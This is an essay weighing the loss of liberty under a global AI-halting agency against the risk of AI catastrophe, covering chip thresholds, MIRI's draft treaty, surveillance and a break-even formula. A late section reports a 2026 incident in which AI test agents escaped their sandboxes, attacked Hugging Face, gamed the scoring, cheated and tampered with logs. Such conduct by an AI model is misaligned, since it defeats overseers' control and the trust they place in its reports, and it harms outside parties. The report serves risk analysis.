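Keeping one model locked in a laboratory takes little freedom from people outside it, but stopping everyone else from building another could restrict anywhere from a few thousand engineers to all of humanity, depending on what the agency has to control.

### From data centres to daily life

An agency could draw its line in at least five places:

| What it controls | Whom it watches | What it forbids without permission | How many people this touches |
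|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centres | Their operators and biggest customers | Training very large models | Thousands: the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff |
| All advanced AI chips | Chip makers, dealers and anyone with a large stock | Owning a big cluster, or selling chips off the books | Up to a million employees of the main chip companies, plus their customers |
| All powerful computers | Anyone who owns one | Owning or programming an unapproved machine | Billions, if "powerful" includes laptops and phones |
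| Everything invented after a set date | Groups large enough to build a rival industry | Making or using newer technology | Few at first, and eventually everyone |
| Daily conduct | Everyone, all the time | Anything that looks like preparation for mass destruction | About 8.3 billion |

The estimates for AI and chip companies come from Scher and colleagues, who counted the contributors to technical papers and the employees of firms such as Samsung. The figure of one million is too high because it includes people who make Samsung's phones and televisions.

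People could lose their privacy without losing access to technology, or the reverse. An agency could film everyone and still let them keep every gadget they owned. If it instead owned every invention since 2040, it might hardly need to watch anyone, but by 2100 it could deny people most of the technology of their time.

### Guarding factories instead of people

Christiano wanted as little surveillance as possible. In his 2016 sketch, the agency guards the entire supply chain for powerful computers, from chemical synthesis to chips, and the police look only for groups large enough to rebuild that chain.

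AI chips are a favorable case for this argument. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but China is a very large state and is doing this openly. TSMC alone has 84,000 employees, so a few hundred criminals would make little progress toward producing such chips themselves.

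The argument is weaker for chips that have already left the factory. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find a data centre with 100,000 of them, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be quite difficult. Investigators would have to go through sales records and question technicians, which is ordinary police work but intrudes more on people's lives than guarding a factory does.

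Each step back along the chain also gives the agency control over more things. Once Christiano extends that control to chemical synthesis, it includes the means of making medicines. People keep their privacy because the agency controls so much else. He thought this was much better than letting everyone own powerful computers and monitoring how they used them. Many people would agree, but they would change their minds if they needed a drug that only the agency could make.

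A finished AI model is also just a file. Somebody who downloads or steals one needs computers to run it, but no factory.

### Watching everyone

The other extreme is what Bostrom calls the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI examines the recordings as they arrive, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something seems suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the video and may ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors, as in most buildings. Encryption doesn't keep their messages private, because the cameras see what they type.

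Bostrom made the names Orwellian on purpose. He described the system to show what the world might need if almost anyone could destroy a city, and did not recommend building it today. But he thought it might soon be affordable. He wrote that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
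| World population | 7.7 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Cost at $140 each | $1.08 trillion | $1.16 trillion |
| World output at market exchange rates | About $88 trillion | About $120 trillion |
| Share of output | 1.2% | Just under 1% |

In 2019 the claim was true only after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries, which raises the figure for world output. By 2026 it was true with or without that adjustment, which brought the share down to just over half a per cent. The $140 was a guess about how far prices might fall, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

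Staffing might be harder. If the software raised one false alarm per person per year and an officer spent ten minutes on each, nearly half a million officers would have to be on duty every day.

Bostrom expects that the system would save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. He also expects that it could help despots prevent rebellions and that people who thought everything was on the record might become guarded and bland.

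He also mentions the cruder alternative of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting mass murder. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would mean 830,000 innocent prisoners worldwide.

### What MIRI's plans would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published some of the strictest detailed plans for halting AI, and they are much closer to inspecting data centres than to filming everyone. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list measures that governments might need and grade how ready the technology is. These are some of the measures that would affect people's freedom most:

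| Measure | Technical readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspect data centres regularly | High |
| Limit the release of downloadable models | High |
| Track where key researchers are and whom they work for | High |
| Monitor researchers' computers and their work | Medium |
| Limit sales of home computers and gaming hardware, or monitor them | Low |

Governments could start tracking scientists immediately because they already know how to follow people, but they know much less about how to supervise a billion laptops. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave home computers alone, but only if dangerous models have not already spread and training one still takes a lot of hardware.

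The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues turns many of these measures into rules. It would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. People would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, and would need approval to move chips, even within a country.

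The number 16 comes from a calculation about time:

time = operations needed ÷ (chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved).

Under the treaty, a rich hobbyist could train a small model unsupervised. Monitoring begins at 10²² operations and the ban at 10²⁴. An H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban.

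Projects between the two limits would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would be on site. The inspectors could examine the code and training data, and would allow only techniques on an approved list. A Brazilian university could need signatures from two foreign governments before it trained a medium-sized model.

Of all the limits, those on research would restrict speech the most. Countries would have to ban work that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including work on better AI chips. They could not fund, publish or teach this work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and governments could track where they worked.

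Scher and colleagues think only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced AI, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences. Many of those attendees would have to find out whether their work was still legal. In an emergency, the treaty's director-general could immediately change which work was legal, and the change could stand for up to 30 days before the American and Chinese governments had to agree to it. The result would resemble the American "born secret" rule for nuclear research.

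### Checking the chips without reading the data

Inspectors can often tell whether a company's chips are training a new model by measuring electricity use, heat and network traffic from outside, without reading the company's files. They can also limit the speed of the connections between chips, which exchange far more data when training a model than when answering users' questions. Slow connections make it hard to train a large new model but still let the chips run an existing one, and nobody has to see what users ask.

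Another method is for the operator to declare what the chips have been doing, and for inspectors to rerun some of the work and compare the results. This is more intrusive because the inspectors need access to the data. For the medium-sized training runs that need approval, the draft treaty lets inspectors look at data only under supervision, requires a log of what they open and forbids them to take any away.

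Future chips might enforce the rules by reporting violations to inspectors or switching off. In 2024 researchers estimated that chips able to withstand tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and Scher and colleagues saw little progress over the following year.

*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company might use one to show that it had stayed below the training limit while keeping its data and methods secret, although such proofs take a lot of computing power for very large computations. Bostrom's related idea is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before a monitoring system can operate, and each official sees only what the job requires.

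Chip owners would still lose some privacy under the treaty. If inspectors can't be confident about what chips are doing, the owner has to turn them off. Armies and intelligence agencies might get more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors, so they could end up with more privacy than less secretive users.

All these methods are better for detecting training than for judging how people use a finished model. Slow cables may prove that a data centre is only answering questions, but not that the questions are harmless. Scher and colleagues did not think this mattered much in August 2025, when existing models did not seem obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement looks out of date after models found weaknesses in encryption in 2026. If using a model can be as dangerous as training one, somebody has to look at what people ask it to do.

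### Why waiting would raise the cost

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. A page of its online supplement, *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, argues that a ban need be no more invasive to the average person than the control of nuclear weapons technology if the world acts now, while advanced AI still takes huge numbers of specialised chips. The page acknowledges that a laptop might be enough in ten years.

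It is reasonable to say that most people would lose little freedom, at least at first. Nobody would search their homes, and they could keep using the AI they already had. But AI researchers would face restrictions more like those on nuclear weapons scientists, which few of them expected when they chose their careers.

But the condition is already becoming harder to meet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall equally fast:

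*n* = 16 ÷ 3ᵗ,

where *t* is the number of years. After one year the limit would be about five chips, and after two and a half years it would be one. A single breakthrough can also do the work of several ordinary advances. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

The best argument for limiting research is that restricting several thousand scientists now could spare billions of people from inspections later. If nobody finds ways to train AI with less computing power, inspectors will have no reason to look at home computers. Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument for the whole regime, that regulating dangerous AI after its release would be much more invasive and might not work. But the argument depends on the research ban holding in every country, and a ban can't undo what researchers have already published.

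Downloadable (open-weight) models shorten the time available. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched their scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where a dangerous model could do harm soonest. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. These figures exclude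 the laboratories' unreleased models, so the true gap is probably larger.

Even ten months is a short time for an agency to react. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models they have already downloaded, and would only prevent them from retraining those models on a large scale.

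The treaty's limit on chips would not help much here, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which fill 1.1 terabytes when stored at one byte each, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory. A model six months behind the best would therefore just about fit on equipment the treaty leaves unmonitored.

An agency that wanted to keep dangerous models out of people's hands would have to block their release or search the world's hard drives for copies afterwards. The American government has so far been reluctant even to block releases. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan to make companies reveal when they use Chinese models, which is meant to discourage their use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

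### What people would go without

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives three examples of what people have done with open AI without asking anyone's permission. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose a cassava plant by holding a phone up to a leaf, even without a signal. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on publicly owned supercomputers, then published its weights, data and code.

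The draft treaty would easily allow the cassava model, which is small enough to run on a phone, and probably the Māori speech models too. Training the Swiss model, Apertus, would have required an exemption. Its largest version has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion pieces of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per piece, this took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the limit. The Swiss consortium hardly seems a danger to humanity, but because the limit is based on computation, it would apply to the consortium as it would to any other developer.

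The loss to medicine is harder to estimate, because the treatments haven't been invented yet. The treaty encourages AI for drug discovery and lets its technical body exempt medical projects from the training limits. But under a halt, patients would still lose any further treatments that more general AI would have discovered. About 60 million people die every year. If those treatments would have prevented 1% of these deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to six million more deaths. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that delay looks much worse to anyone who cares a lot about people now alive, since they would keep dying of old age during it.

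People could lose far more under an agency that controlled all technology developed after a certain date. A 2024 study led by the World Health Organization estimated that the measles vaccine, introduced in 1963, had saved about 94 million lives over the previous fifty years. An agency with sole control of post-1950 technology could have distributed the vaccine, and a decent one would have. But somebody would have had to invent it first, and only the agency's scientists would have been allowed to use modern equipment.

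Slower growth adds up in the same way. Suppose world output would have grown by 3% a year, and a halt reduced this to 2.5%. After twenty years people would be about 9% poorer than without the halt. That is roughly nine times the share of output that the Panopticon would take, so the option that intrudes least on privacy could be the more expensive one. The half-point reduction is an invented figure, though, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much general AI would add to growth.

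### Thierer's case against government control

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that officials should not try to make these choices at all. He wrote it that June, after Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies and Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in some of them. Thierer calls such plans "AI socialism" and writes that they all assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

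Thierer mainly argues that markets are a process of discovery. Companies try many ideas, most of them fail, and customers find out which ones work. When the government owns part of the industry, officials have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and the experiments they reject never happen. He adds that governments have a poor record of controlling important technologies, especially those for information and communication, and that their control has harmed competition, speech and freedom. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everybody.

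MIRI can reply that it does not want the government to own AI companies. Its treaty would also bar governments from building superintelligence, so no official would pick a winner. This answers the charge of socialism but not the argument about discovery. A list of approved training techniques is the kind of official choice that Thierer objects to. Inspectors in Washington and Beijing are unlikely to know which unapproved technique would have turned out to be both safe and useful.

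A better reply is that trial and error only works if people survive the errors. Customers can respond to a bad phone by buying a different one next time, but they can't respond to a mistake that kills them. Thierer's argument is therefore strong against controls on ordinary AI and much weaker against a ban on systems that might cause a catastrophe, but inspectors often couldn't tell in advance which kind of system they were looking at.

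### Turnkey totalitarianism

Some people fear a system of control more than the rules for its use, because a government might build it for good reasons and use it properly for years before a worse government came to power and inherited it. In *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, Borders credits the title phrase to the privacy analyst Julian Sanchez. Bostrom quotes Sanchez's example of compulsory cameras in people's homes that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez argued that even if the police respected the law, the cameras would be hard to remove and too useful to anyone who wanted to abuse them.

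Bostrom accepts that building such a system is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. But a surveillance system designed carefully in calm times might prevent frightened politicians from building a worse one in a crisis. They might equally well keep the careful system and remove its safeguards, though.

Borders doubts that any safeguards would last. He points out that states have killed far more people than individuals or companies have, and that politics tends to reward arrogant and ruthless people. He proposes reducing the number of people willing to use violence instead, but admits that this would remove only part of the danger. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* calls MIRI's list of technical requirements "unsettlingly authoritarian" and favours voluntary standards, private certification and insurance. It concedes that central control works faster in an acute crisis. Voluntary standards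 also do nothing about a developer who refuses to adopt them.

How much a tyrant would gain depends on what the agency had built. A register of large data centres would add little, because it is mostly a list of buildings that a government could find anyway, while the Panopticon would give a tyrant nearly everything they needed at once.

The draft treaty's most worrying provision for freedom allows inspectors to require a remote switch in monitored chips, so that the treaty's executive council can disable them if it can't verify what they are doing. The switch would help stop a secret training run, but as hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties come to depend on AI, whoever controls it could also silence or cripple them without using force. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. That protects Americans and Chinese from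 each other's governments, but it would give less protection to people in a country that was in a dispute with both.

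## Is the danger of tyranny worse than the danger from unsafe AI?

Most people who argue about a controlling agency weigh the danger of a switch that lets two governments cripple everyone else's computers against the danger of an AI that nobody can switch off, though a few refuse to compare the two.

### Liberty at any price

In 2016 a commenter under *Recent AI control posts* argued that even existential risk could not justify denying people basic liberties. People killed in an AI catastrophe would lose those liberties too. The commenter may prefer death to losing them, but the catastrophe would also kill billions of people who would rather live under an agency.

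That reply is strongest if the agency is the only way to survive. In practice, the agency would only lower the chance of a catastrophe. If any reduction were enough to justify it, a one-in-a-billion reduction would justify making everyone wear one of Bostrom's cameras around their neck. The reply also assumes that the survivors might win their freedom back. East Germans did in 1989, after forty years, but people under a ruler whom nobody could ever remove would not, and neither would their descendants.

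The commenter's principle also depends on which liberties count as "basic". Most lists include speaking, worshipping and moving about, but not owning more than sixteen H100 chips. Someone could hold the principle and still accept a limit on giant data centres, though they would have trouble accepting a treaty that stops scientists from publishing.

Michael Huemer, who distrusts all governments, had long thought that there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) concedes that existential risk provides an argument "that is hard to answer". He worries that people ignore dangers until they look imminent, and that one day a danger won't look imminent until it is too late to stop.

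In a passage quoted in *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer begins with the mildest remedy, controlling only the technologies that could kill millions of people. He thinks this has worked so far because there are few such technologies, and that it may fail when there are more. He can see a case for "a pretty intrusive state", though he is not defending censorship or concentration camps.

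John Locke gave the classic warning against seeking safety by giving one man absolute power. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he wrote that people who did this to escape the dangers of life without a government would have to be very foolish, guarding against polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be devoured by lions.

Locke thought that accepting an absolute ruler for protection against violent neighbours was a bad bargain, because a ruler with an army can do far more harm than a neighbour can. His objection rests on comparing the two dangers, so it counts against the agency only if unsafe AI is a much smaller danger than tyranny. If AI could kill everyone, both dangers are grave, and somebody has to estimate how bad and how likely each one is.

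### A break-even test

Central control is worth having if

(*a* − *b*) × *E* > *t* × *T* + *c*.

The left side is the harm that the agency prevents on average, and the right side is the harm it does:

- ***a* and *b*** are the chances of an AI catastrophe without the agency and with it.
- ***E*** is how bad that catastrophe would be.
- ***t*** is the chance of lasting tyranny that the agency adds.
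- ***T*** is how bad lasting tyranny would be.
- ***c*** is the liberty that people lose for certain, even if the agency behaves perfectly.

Let *E* be 100 and *c* be 1, so that the certain loss of liberty is a hundredth as bad as the catastrophe. The real size of *c* depends on whether the agency must monitor only data centres or everyone. Suppose also that the agency adds a 5% chance of lasting tyranny.

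If the agency cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, it prevents 6 units of harm. The two sides balance when 6 = 0.05 × *T* + 1, so *T* = 100. The agency is then worth having unless lasting tyranny would be worse than the catastrophe. If the agency cuts the chance from 4% to 2%, it prevents only 2 units, and the break-even value of *T* falls to 20. Anyone who thinks lasting tyranny is at least a quarter as bad as the catastrophe should then reject the agency.

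The table gives the balancing value of *T* for other cases.

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Agency adds 1% chance of tyranny | Agency adds 5% | Agency adds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 4% | 500 | 100 | 25 |
| Falls from 4% to 2% | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Falls from 2% to 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the certain loss of liberty cancels out the agency's whole benefit, so even a tiny risk of tyranny means the agency would do more harm than good. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is very unlikely can therefore oppose the agency without believing it would become a tyranny.

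People who care about future generations will choose different scores from people who care mainly about those now alive. Extinction would prevent all future lives, perhaps over millions of years. Compared with that, a tyranny that ended after a thousand years would be a small loss, and today's restrictions on computers would matter very little. A tyranny that never ended could ruin that same long future, so its score would rise along with *E*.

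### Tyranny without an agency, and unsafe AI inside one

The formula counts only the added chance of tyranny because tyranny could also arise without the agency. A company with a decisive lead might seize power, or an authoritarian country might win the race to build superintelligence. If the chance of lasting tyranny is 4% without the agency and 9% with it, *t* is 5%. But if the agency mainly prevented coups by companies and the chance fell to 3%, *t* would be −1%, and the fear of tyranny would be a reason to create the agency.

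In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, discusses how a slowdown could reduce or increase the danger of tyranny. It would give people time to protect their checks and balances before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. It could also concentrate power in whoever enforces it, or let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones. Carlsmith does not estimate the net effect, and he warns people whose main worry is unsafe AI not to assume that restraint helps equally with every other danger.

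The agency might also build unsafe AI itself. Suppose a single global laboratory ends the race but leaves nobody outside who can find its mistakes, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 10% to 9%. The certain loss of liberty would cancel that benefit. If the chance instead rose to 12%, the agency would do harm even if it were perfectly democratic and nobody ever abused it.

A ban that also applies to the agency should greatly lower *b* while it lasts, because no one is building the dangerous system. It should also lower *t*, since the enforcers have no secret AI. The same person can therefore use the formula to reject a global laboratory and accept a global ban.

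A ban also leaves people exposed to other disasters that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. Carlsmith cites Toby Ord's estimate of about a 6% existential risk from sources other than AI over the next hundred years. If that risk is spread evenly, a ten-year delay adds at most 0.6 percentage points, or 0.6 units of harm. This would only slightly reduce the benefit of the agency that prevents 6 units, but it would cancel almost a third of the benefit of the one that prevents 2.

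### How likely is a tyranny that lasts?

In *The totalitarian threat*, part of a book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered regimes that try to control the whole of life, as Stalin's and Mao's did. In a passage that Econlib (2008) published, he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He admitted that this involved guesswork.

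In the chapter, Caplan also gives an estimate of 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one.

The gap comes from his account of why such regimes have ended. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and China changed from within after their founding tyrants died. Caplan explained on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state can last only if it produces successors who still believe in it. Contact with richer and freer countries demoralises these successors, but while free countries exist, the state can't prevent that contact without falling dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world state would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders in ignorance.

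This mechanism could apply to a technology agency even if every country survived. A corrupt agency with sole use of advanced AI would not fear falling behind, however free and prosperous Denmark remained. But its officials could still visit Denmark and might come to prefer life there. Such an agency seems less dangerous than Caplan's single world state and more dangerous than the present collection of countries, so the range for *t* is very wide. A licensing body that owned no advanced AI would be nearer the bottom of that range.

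Herb Kahler, one of Caplan's readers, replied that a world government would have no foreign enemy, which is the despot's favourite excuse for taking extraordinary powers. This is a good point about an ordinary world government, but it is weaker against an agency that exists to fight an emergency, because its leaders could always claim that somebody was secretly building a superintelligence.

In *Stable totalitarianism*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which focuses on social impact, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism in roughly the next century below 1%. A totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and the estimate comes from multiplying rough guesses for such steps. The last step is the hardest, because other people would resist. Even if technology made permanent rule possible and a dictator attempted it, 80,000 Hours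 put the chance of success at only 5%.

These estimates are closer than they look, because a 5% chance over a thousand years, spread evenly, is about half a per cent per century. But neither figure can simply replace *t*, since both are estimates of the total chance of lasting tyranny, not of the part a controlling agency would add.

Advanced AI also weakens each of the forces that ended past regimes. It could give one state a decisive military lead, watch for resistance at home, and solve the problem of succession. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who leaves an AI in charge of the army and the police, with instructions to pursue the same goals for ever. Error-correcting codes, which protect digital files from damage, could keep those goals from changing. Caplan made his estimate in 2008, long before anyone had to take this possibility seriously, so it may now be too low. AI might also help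 dissidents share information, but they would need access to it.

### Lock-in compared with extinction

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) classes both permanent tyranny and extinction as existential catastrophes because both destroy humanity's long-term potential. Humanity could go extinct, civilisation could collapse with no hope of being rebuilt, or civilisation could survive "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord calls the last of these an unrecoverable dystopia, and in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books he described one version of it as a world in chains.

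Ord distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, dystopias that a few people force on everyone else, and dystopias that most people are content with. A captured agency would most obviously produce the second kind. Uncontrolled competition could produce the first, if every company and country had to do something terrible to keep up. The third is the hardest to escape, because nobody would be trying to leave. An agency might create a mild version of the third kind without any policing if it persuaded everyone that a harmless technology was dangerous.

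80,000 Hours goes further and calls a permanent totalitarian regime a fate "as bad (or even worse) than extinction". Whether it would be worse depends on what life under it was like. If people had nothing to live for but suffered little, the future might be worth about as much as an empty one. If a cruel regime kept billions of people in misery forever, extinction would be preferable. But many unfree people have had lives worth living, even under terrible governments. A permanent dictatorship that left people mostly alone would be far better than nobody existing.

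The best guess for *T* is therefore an average over very different outcomes. Suppose there is a 70% chance that people eventually overthrow the tyranny, and that this outcome scores 10. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a permanent regime as bad as extinction, with a score of 100, and a 5% chance of permanent misery, with a score of 500. These invented figures give

*T* = 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.05 × 500 = 57.

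The 5% chance of permanent misery contributes as much to *T* as the 25% chance of an ordinary lock-in. With *T* at 57, the agency that cuts the risk from 10% to 4% is worth having, but the one that cuts it from 4% to 2% is not. If people were certain to overthrow the tyranny, *T* would be 10 and both agencies would be worth having.

An AI catastrophe need not mean extinction either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over the future and any way to regain it. Disempowered people might still be alive and even prosperous. Life under kindly machines that ignored human wishes could be much like life under a kindly dictator who did the same, so anyone who rates one of these outcomes worse than the other should have a reason.

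### What the experts fear

The value of *a* matters a great deal, but informed people's estimates of it differ enormously. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at one in ten. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, specialists estimated about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, estimated 0.38%.

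An agency could prevent up to 10 units of harm by Ord's figure but at most 0.38 by the superforecasters', which is less than the certain loss of liberty in the worked examples. However, the superforecasters made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed, and progress since then has been much faster than most people expected.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that covered both dangers. The survey was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. The first of its three rounds began in September 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

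The experts rated only those of the 24 risks that they knew about. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm to society such as "authoritarian lock-in". They did this once assuming business as usual, and once assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

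| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts did not regard either danger as clearly greater. The 95% confidence intervals overlap a great deal, at 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for centralised power. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included centralised power and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities.

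Putting these percentages into the formula would be a mistake. A financial loss of $100 billion is nowhere near as bad as extinction, and "centralisation of power" included an unfair distribution of wealth as well as tyranny. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might belong in the same category as a hundred million deaths instead of one million. The experts were also not trained forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks are probably more worried than their colleagues.

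The study's comparison between the two worlds is more useful. Experts expected ordinary precautions to reduce both the danger from AI and the danger from concentrated power, so at least some measures do not require people to choose between them. But they expected a larger reduction for dangerous capabilities (nearly ten percentage points) than for centralised power (seven). One participant called centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Nobody asked the experts about a global agency, which might have moved the two figures in opposite directions.

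### The break-in of July 2026

Ten months after the survey began, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It had put each agent in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep it away from other agents and outside systems. The agents found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate at the company for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

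Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked on every problem. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with the logs. This all happened between 7 and 13 July.

Earlier evidence of such behaviour came mostly from artificial experiments, which Uuk and colleagues identified as its main weakness. This incident also began in a test, but the company the agents attacked was real. Hundreds of agents coordinated against their developer's wishes, and the barriers meant to separate them failed. Anybody whose estimate of *a* rested on the belief that AI systems would never do this should raise that estimate.

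It is harder to say by how much. The agents were trying to get a good score, not to take over the world, and people were able to investigate afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step towards an existential catastrophe needs its own evidence. A system has to cause real harm, the harm has to spread very widely, attempts to intervene have to fail, and so do attempts to recover. The break-in is good evidence for the beginning of this chain but gives little evidence about the end, though more capable agents might get further along it.

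The incident is also relevant to *b*. A global laboratory would run similar tests with similar sandboxes, perhaps more carefully, but after a failure there might be nobody outside the laboratory qualified to investigate.

### Why thoughtful people disagree

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks fear of catastrophe can lead to tyranny. He gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and journalists obtained recordings. He warned of the Antichrist, a worldwide tyrant who would win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Paul's letters in the New Testament. Thiel's examples of the type included the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

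Apart from its theology, this argument is close to Caplan's warning that "unification itself is the greater threat". It describes how a tyranny might begin but gives no reason to think that one is likely. People have feared nuclear war since 1945, and that fear led to a treaty and inspections but not to a world state. The great totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century grew out of wars, revolutions and economic collapse. Still, a danger that most voters can't assess for themselves would give a government that wanted more power an excellent excuse to take it.

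Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes a more careful argument in *All Watched Over* (July 2026). He accepts that the risks of unsafe AI are real, but so were some of the threats that governments have used to take away people's freedom. There were many Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, when officials and employers ruined people over suspected communist sympathies. The NSA was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed how much it was collecting about ordinary people. Barak thinks that in hindsight neither trade of freedom for security was worthwhile.

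He concludes that nobody should have "a monopoly on intelligence", whether a government, a safety-conscious company or a well-behaved AI. He would invest in safeguards and judge both the risks and the remedies by evidence, without aiming for perfect safety. He also doubts that centralised means can produce a decentralised future, since bloody revolutions often lead to authoritarian regimes.

His examples support the second of these worries less well than the first. McCarthy lost his influence within a few years, and Congress restricted some of the NSA's surveillance in 2015. The examples show that frightened democracies give up too much for safety, which is a reason to expect a high *c*, but they also show democracies correcting their mistakes. This would be different if the agency could prevent the correction. Lessons from past scares are also biased, because if people had done too little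 and everyone had died, nobody would be left to regret it.

Carlsmith gives more weight to that possibility. Some critics of restraint oppose slowing down even though they accept that, in some realistic cases, humanity survives only by doing so. He writes that in those cases their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He wants governments to be able to stop AI development if the evidence shows that they must.

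He illustrates the stakes with a hypothetical race between two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you have reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so you have a strong reason to hold back. Each side might keep a promise to hold back without a world agency to enforce it, if it trusted the other and shared this view of the danger.

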